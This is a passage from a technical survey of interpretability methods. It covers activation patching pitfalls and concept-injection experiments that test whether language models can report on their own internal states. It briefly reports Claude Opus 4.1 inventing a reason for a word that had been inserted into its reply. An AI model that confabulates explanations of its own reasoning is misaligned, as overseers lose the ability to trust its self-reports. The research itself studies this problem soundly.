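On this account, a text edit has less effect when it conflicts with nearby text, and a patch has less effect when it replaces too few of the relevant activations. Conflicting text was the larger problem in the addition tasks, while incomplete patches were the larger problem in the lookup tasks. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the studies used different models and scored different outputs. One scored the next number, and the other scored the final answer.

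We could test this directly by writing the name twice in the lookup task, as in "The keeper of Zorb is Mek. The rival of Mek is", and changing only the second "Mek" to "Sava". If the account is right, the text edit should now often fail, while a middle-layer patch should succeed more often. Using one-token names would rule out partly replaced names as the cause of the remaining gap.

### Self-repair can hide reliance

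Redundancy inside the network can mislead an experimenter in the same way as a second copy in the text. For example, a component might output a value u and have a backup that outputs u only when the component fails. Removing the component then leaves the total output at u, so an experimenter may conclude that the component does nothing, although it normally supplies the whole output.

This toy model comes from *The Hydra Effect*, which reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. Replacing one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's top answer. Some late multilayer perceptrons, which usually lower that answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for most of the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup heads", which take over when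 other heads are disabled. One proposed cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the 7-billion-parameter model had trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single attention heads in several model families and on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's score with how far the score falls when they replace the head's output. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

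Part of this repair happens without any backup, because the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before the final output. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so whatever remains is divided by a smaller factor and has more effect on the output. For example, suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head should lower the score to 9.5, but if the factor also shrinks by about 2%, the score becomes 9.69. The loss is then 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

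Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, a layer's contribution partly opposed that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers altered the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Numbers, dates and punctuation had some of the highest rates of correction. So later layers partly cancelling a patch isn't enough to show that the model has detected an error.

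To measure self-repair, an experimenter can hold the later components at their values from the original run and repeat the patch. Comparing the result with that of the ordinary patch shows how much the later components compensated. The frozen-attention test uses the same idea. Holding components fixed also blocks the patched part's normal indirect effects, so the experimenter needs both results. When researchers suspect redundancy, they can change all the likely copies together, as Kang and colleagues did with the two 511s.

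### Dormant pathways can suggest reliance that is absent

The opposite mistake can happen when researchers patch only one direction within a hidden state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a network that has three hidden units and simply outputs its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

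Now suppose we patch a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output of the x = 5 run, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The patch used the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally zero.

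In GPT-2 Small, each multilayer perceptron has a hidden layer with 3,072 dimensions but an output with only 768, so the hidden layer can change along at least three quarters of its dimensions without affecting the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one such layer to carry the order of two names in a sentence. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name a patch removed, where 100% means the model prefers neither name.

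| What the patch replaces | Trained direction | Same direction, disconnected part removed | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of the perceptron | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole layer had the opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. The researchers argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion because every earlier contribution at that position has to pass through the stream.

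Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for disconnected parts also rejects directions that carry the signal. In the three-unit network, they applied it to the third unit, which carries the signal. Some combinations of the second and third units cancel out in the output, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. With that part removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a direction is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the units in this example depend on the choice of coordinates.

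Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the direction in GPT-2 had little effect, since it changed only 4.2% of predictions. Measuring the percentage of the model's preference that is lost can exaggerate small shifts. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses half of its preference for that name but still gives the same answer. They also point out that, in a second experiment on recalled facts, the original study trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

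These criticisms of the evidence are fair, but the practical warning still holds. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the perceptron random weights, and a random layer can't have learned to represent the order of names. Researchers who train a direction should therefore use many examples, test it on new ones, and compare it with a patch of the whole component. The problem mainly affects patches of selected directions, such as the learned swap in the study of carrying digits. It is less of a concern for a patch that replaces the entire residual stream at a reasoning token.

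### States that the model never produces

A more general problem is that an intervention can create a combination of values that never occurs in an ordinary run. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any shape, swapping coordinates between points inside it will eventually produce a point outside it. The paper also reports that three common methods produced states outside the model's usual distribution: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding states with sparse autoencoders, and swapping trained directions.

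An unusual state created by an intervention is often harmless, because the unusual part may lie in a direction that later layers ignore. But it can also activate a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts states into classes A and B, where a positive score means A. Adding the average difference between the classes turns the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5, but this doesn't show what normally makes a state an A, because the whole score comes from a unit that is inactive for every normal example of either class. Moving the state to the nearest point between the normal A states switches that unit off, and the score returns to 0.

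The average of the two normal A states in this example also scores 0, although each state scores above 0. A vector built from averages may therefore point to a state in which the network behaves like neither group, which is a reason for caution about the steering experiments described earlier.

An unusual state can also seem harmless in one context but change the output in another. In an extended version of the network, the altered state still gives A when a context value is below 0.75 but gives C above that, whereas an ordinary state gives C only above 1. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

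Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states are from normal ones and repeating the intervention in several contexts. When training a direction to swap, researchers can also penalise altered states that stray from the average of normal states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to normal ones without making the swaps less accurate. Keeping them closer reduces the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't rule it out.

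Patching a whole hidden state avoids part of the problem, but the patched state still doesn't match the rest of the run. The patched vector looks normal on its own, so experimenters should also compare the states at later positions and layers with normal ones.

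## Asking a model about a state placed in its activations

Concept injection deliberately creates a state that doesn't match the rest of the run, which is an unwanted side effect in most patching experiments. Researchers add a direction for a known concept, such as "bread", to the hidden states, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model whether it notices anything. The text doesn't show which runs contain an injection, so if the model's answers track the injections, they must depend on its internal state and not on an inference from the prompt.

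### Lindsey's test of self-reports

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. To compute the vector for a word, Lindsey took the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average of the same state for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and that some trials were controls, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

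Lindsey sets four criteria for a self-report:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is correct.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state did. A model might correctly call itself a transformer only because its training taught it to.
- Internality: the influence doesn't run through the model's own output. A model that keeps writing about bread could work out from its text that something is pushing it.
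- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it. A push towards the word "love" could produce "I am thinking about love" without any such step.

Lindsey doesn't demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, but the yes-or-no question is meant to provide indirect evidence for it. Pushing the model towards "bread" gives it no obvious reason to say "yes".

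A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was two thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

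The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at that concept.

### Asking whether the model meant a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments combines a text edit with an injection. The model reads a sentence and has to say the word that comes to mind. The experimenter fills in its reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asks whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The text stays the same in every condition:

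| Concept injected | Where | Opus 4.1's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Usually calls the word an accident |
| The word in the reply | The sentence, before the reply | Calls it an accident much less often |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the reply | Changes less than with the matching word |
| The word in the reply | The question, after the reply | Shows no similar change |

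If the model judged only from the text, its answer would be the same in all four rows. The third row makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation. The fourth row suggests that the concept has to be present before the reply, so having "bread" active when the model answers the question isn't enough. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer. Injection at the layer that worked best in the first experiment had no effect here, so the two kinds of report probably use different mechanisms.

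Lindsey interprets the result as the model consulting an earlier intention, but the injection may instead have changed how the model interprets the sentence. If the altered states connect the sentence with bread, the model could accept "bread" as a reasonable association without any record of what it had planned to say. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model could copy every word correctly and still make that association. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

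A model can disown a reply without having access to its internal states. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model disowned a corrupted reply because spaces were missing after punctuation, an error visible in the text. Lindsey's experiment provides evidence of access because the model's answer changed even though the text stayed the same.

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using states from another prompt instead of a constructed vector. The user asked the model to think of a food, and the experimenters started its reply with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model usually reported that someone else had written the opening. The experimenters then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's prompt with those from a prompt asking for a description of haggis. They tested five topics, such as food and sport, in which the model had reliably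 detected the inserted opening. The probability that it reported an insertion, initially between 0.56 and 0.99, fell to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse change made the model deny writing replies it had written. The patch worked even when the experimenters applied it after the reply, so the model seems to compare the prompt with the reply only when it has to judge who wrote the reply.

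These states come from an ordinary run, but replacing all of a prompt's keys and values affects later tokens in nearly the same way as rewriting the prompt. The model's context now in effect contains a request to describe haggis. A reply about haggis fits that request, so the model's verdict may depend on this match rather than on a stored intention. Lindsey's injection is less natural, but it adds something that the prompt's words don't supply.

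### Whether injection makes every answer "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally says "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This control could miss a general bias, because the model may favor "no" much more strongly on an absurd question than on one about its internal state. Suppose an injection raises the score of "yes" by 3 relative to "no". If "yes" starts 3 below "no", its probability rises from 5% to 50%. If it starts 10 below, its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the answer almost never changes.

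*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the scores themselves in Llama 3.1 8B. With the strongest injection at the first layer, detection looked 97.3% accurate after correction for the model's usual preference for "no". But the injection raised the relative score of "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in this model and cautions that larger models may not have it.

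A general tendency to answer "yes" can't help a model locate an injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the same small model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). It could do neither when the injection was in later layers. Injecting at an early layer is close to changing the words, so the model may simply have picked the sentence that looked most out of place. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested this kind of explanation with ten candidate tokens. Three models located the injected token more often than chance, but accuracy stayed low when the experimenters put the concept word in the text instead.

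*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested larger models with 821 concepts and with control questions that more closely resembled the detection question. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the control trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But at many layers, the injected Qwen model was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at a layer where this bias toward "yes" was low, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of replies and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the detection question more often than to these control questions, so some of the effect remains, but the raw detection rates overstate it.

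Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the injection before asking about it. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, so any later influence had to come through the KV cache. When the prompt only described the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer can access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The injection shifted answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but it shifted answers to questions with common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. An injection may therefore have more effect when the model is unsure. The added explanation doesn't help every model, since it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

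### Whether the report goes through the state it describes

A correct report can depend on the injection without depending on the state it describes, which researchers call causal bypassing. This is an obvious possibility when the model names the injected concept, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has registered anything about its own state. Bypassing is less likely when the model reports only whether it received an injection, since bread has nothing to do with injections. It would still occur if the injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

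Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma3-27B detects a concept vector added to its activations. Their results suggest that detection doesn't depend on a single "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's. In 23.3% of these pairs, the difference triggered detection whichever vector was subtracted from the other. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of these two opposite vectors should trigger it.

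The experimenters traced detection to two groups of features. One group, called gates, normally promotes the answer "no". The other, called evidence carriers, responds to many kinds of injection and suppresses the gates. When they returned the most important gates to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is causal evidence that detection takes a more complicated route than a push towards "yes". However, many of the gates are also active before negative answers to other questions, so the injections might suppress "no" in general. To rule this out, one could check that the same injections leave the gates active when the model answers a factual question.

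The rate of reports also depends on training. Before post-training, the model reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one. After post-training, in tests with weaker injections, removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a trained tendency to deny having internal states.

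### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting its content. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the content, we would expect more of its mistakes to be related to the injected concept.

The experimenters also combined the injection with a text edit. The model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the test question, and they replaced this reply with the concept word, such as "Bread". The edit never led either model to report an injection when there was none. When there was an injection, the edit raised Qwen's rate of naming the concept correctly by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In another test, the experimenters stopped the injection before the reply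 began. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Many of the correct names therefore probably depended on the injection continuing during the reply.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more access to content, even though they removed the injection before asking. The model chose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, so a tendency to say "death" wouldn't by itself produce the right number. They recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept when they used the best of 24 prompts and read the prediction from a layer near the end. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". They accept that the injected content may only persist and affect the choice, without the model recognising it as injected.

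### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish a changed state from changed text. Besides injection and no intervention, it included a third condition in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought, which is understandable if the only alternative is that nothing happened. Adding "the prompt was manipulated" as an option gave a stronger result. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

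Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may track irregularity in general. Lederman and Mahowald's study, which included a visible concept word, shows that not every oddity in the text triggers a report, but a single word is a much weaker disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed.

Lindsey had tested whether a model can distinguish an injected concept from the text it is reading. When a concept was injected into the activations at a sentence's tokens, Opus 4.1 could often both name a word related to the concept as its "thought" and copy the sentence exactly. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the design to images. A model must name the main object it sees, say whether it detects an injection and name the injected concept. It passes only if it names the concept correctly and doesn't report seeing it in the picture. These tests show whether injected content stays separate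 from the input, but not whether the model can tell what caused an unusual state.

### Reporting a state and using it

A model may fail to report a state that still affects its output. When Macar and colleagues restored the gates, detection fell by about three quarters, and the model usually denied the injection. But when they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept, restoring the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

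None of these experiments gives the model a problem whose solution depends on the injected concept, so they can't show whether ordinary problem solving relies on such states. In the Zorb example, an experimenter could shift the hidden states at "Mek" towards those at "Sava", record the answer, and then ask whether the model had detected a change. If the answer became "Brin", the altered state influenced the lookup, even if the model denied noticing anything. If the model reported the change but still answered "Tolu", the altered state affected the report without determining the answer.
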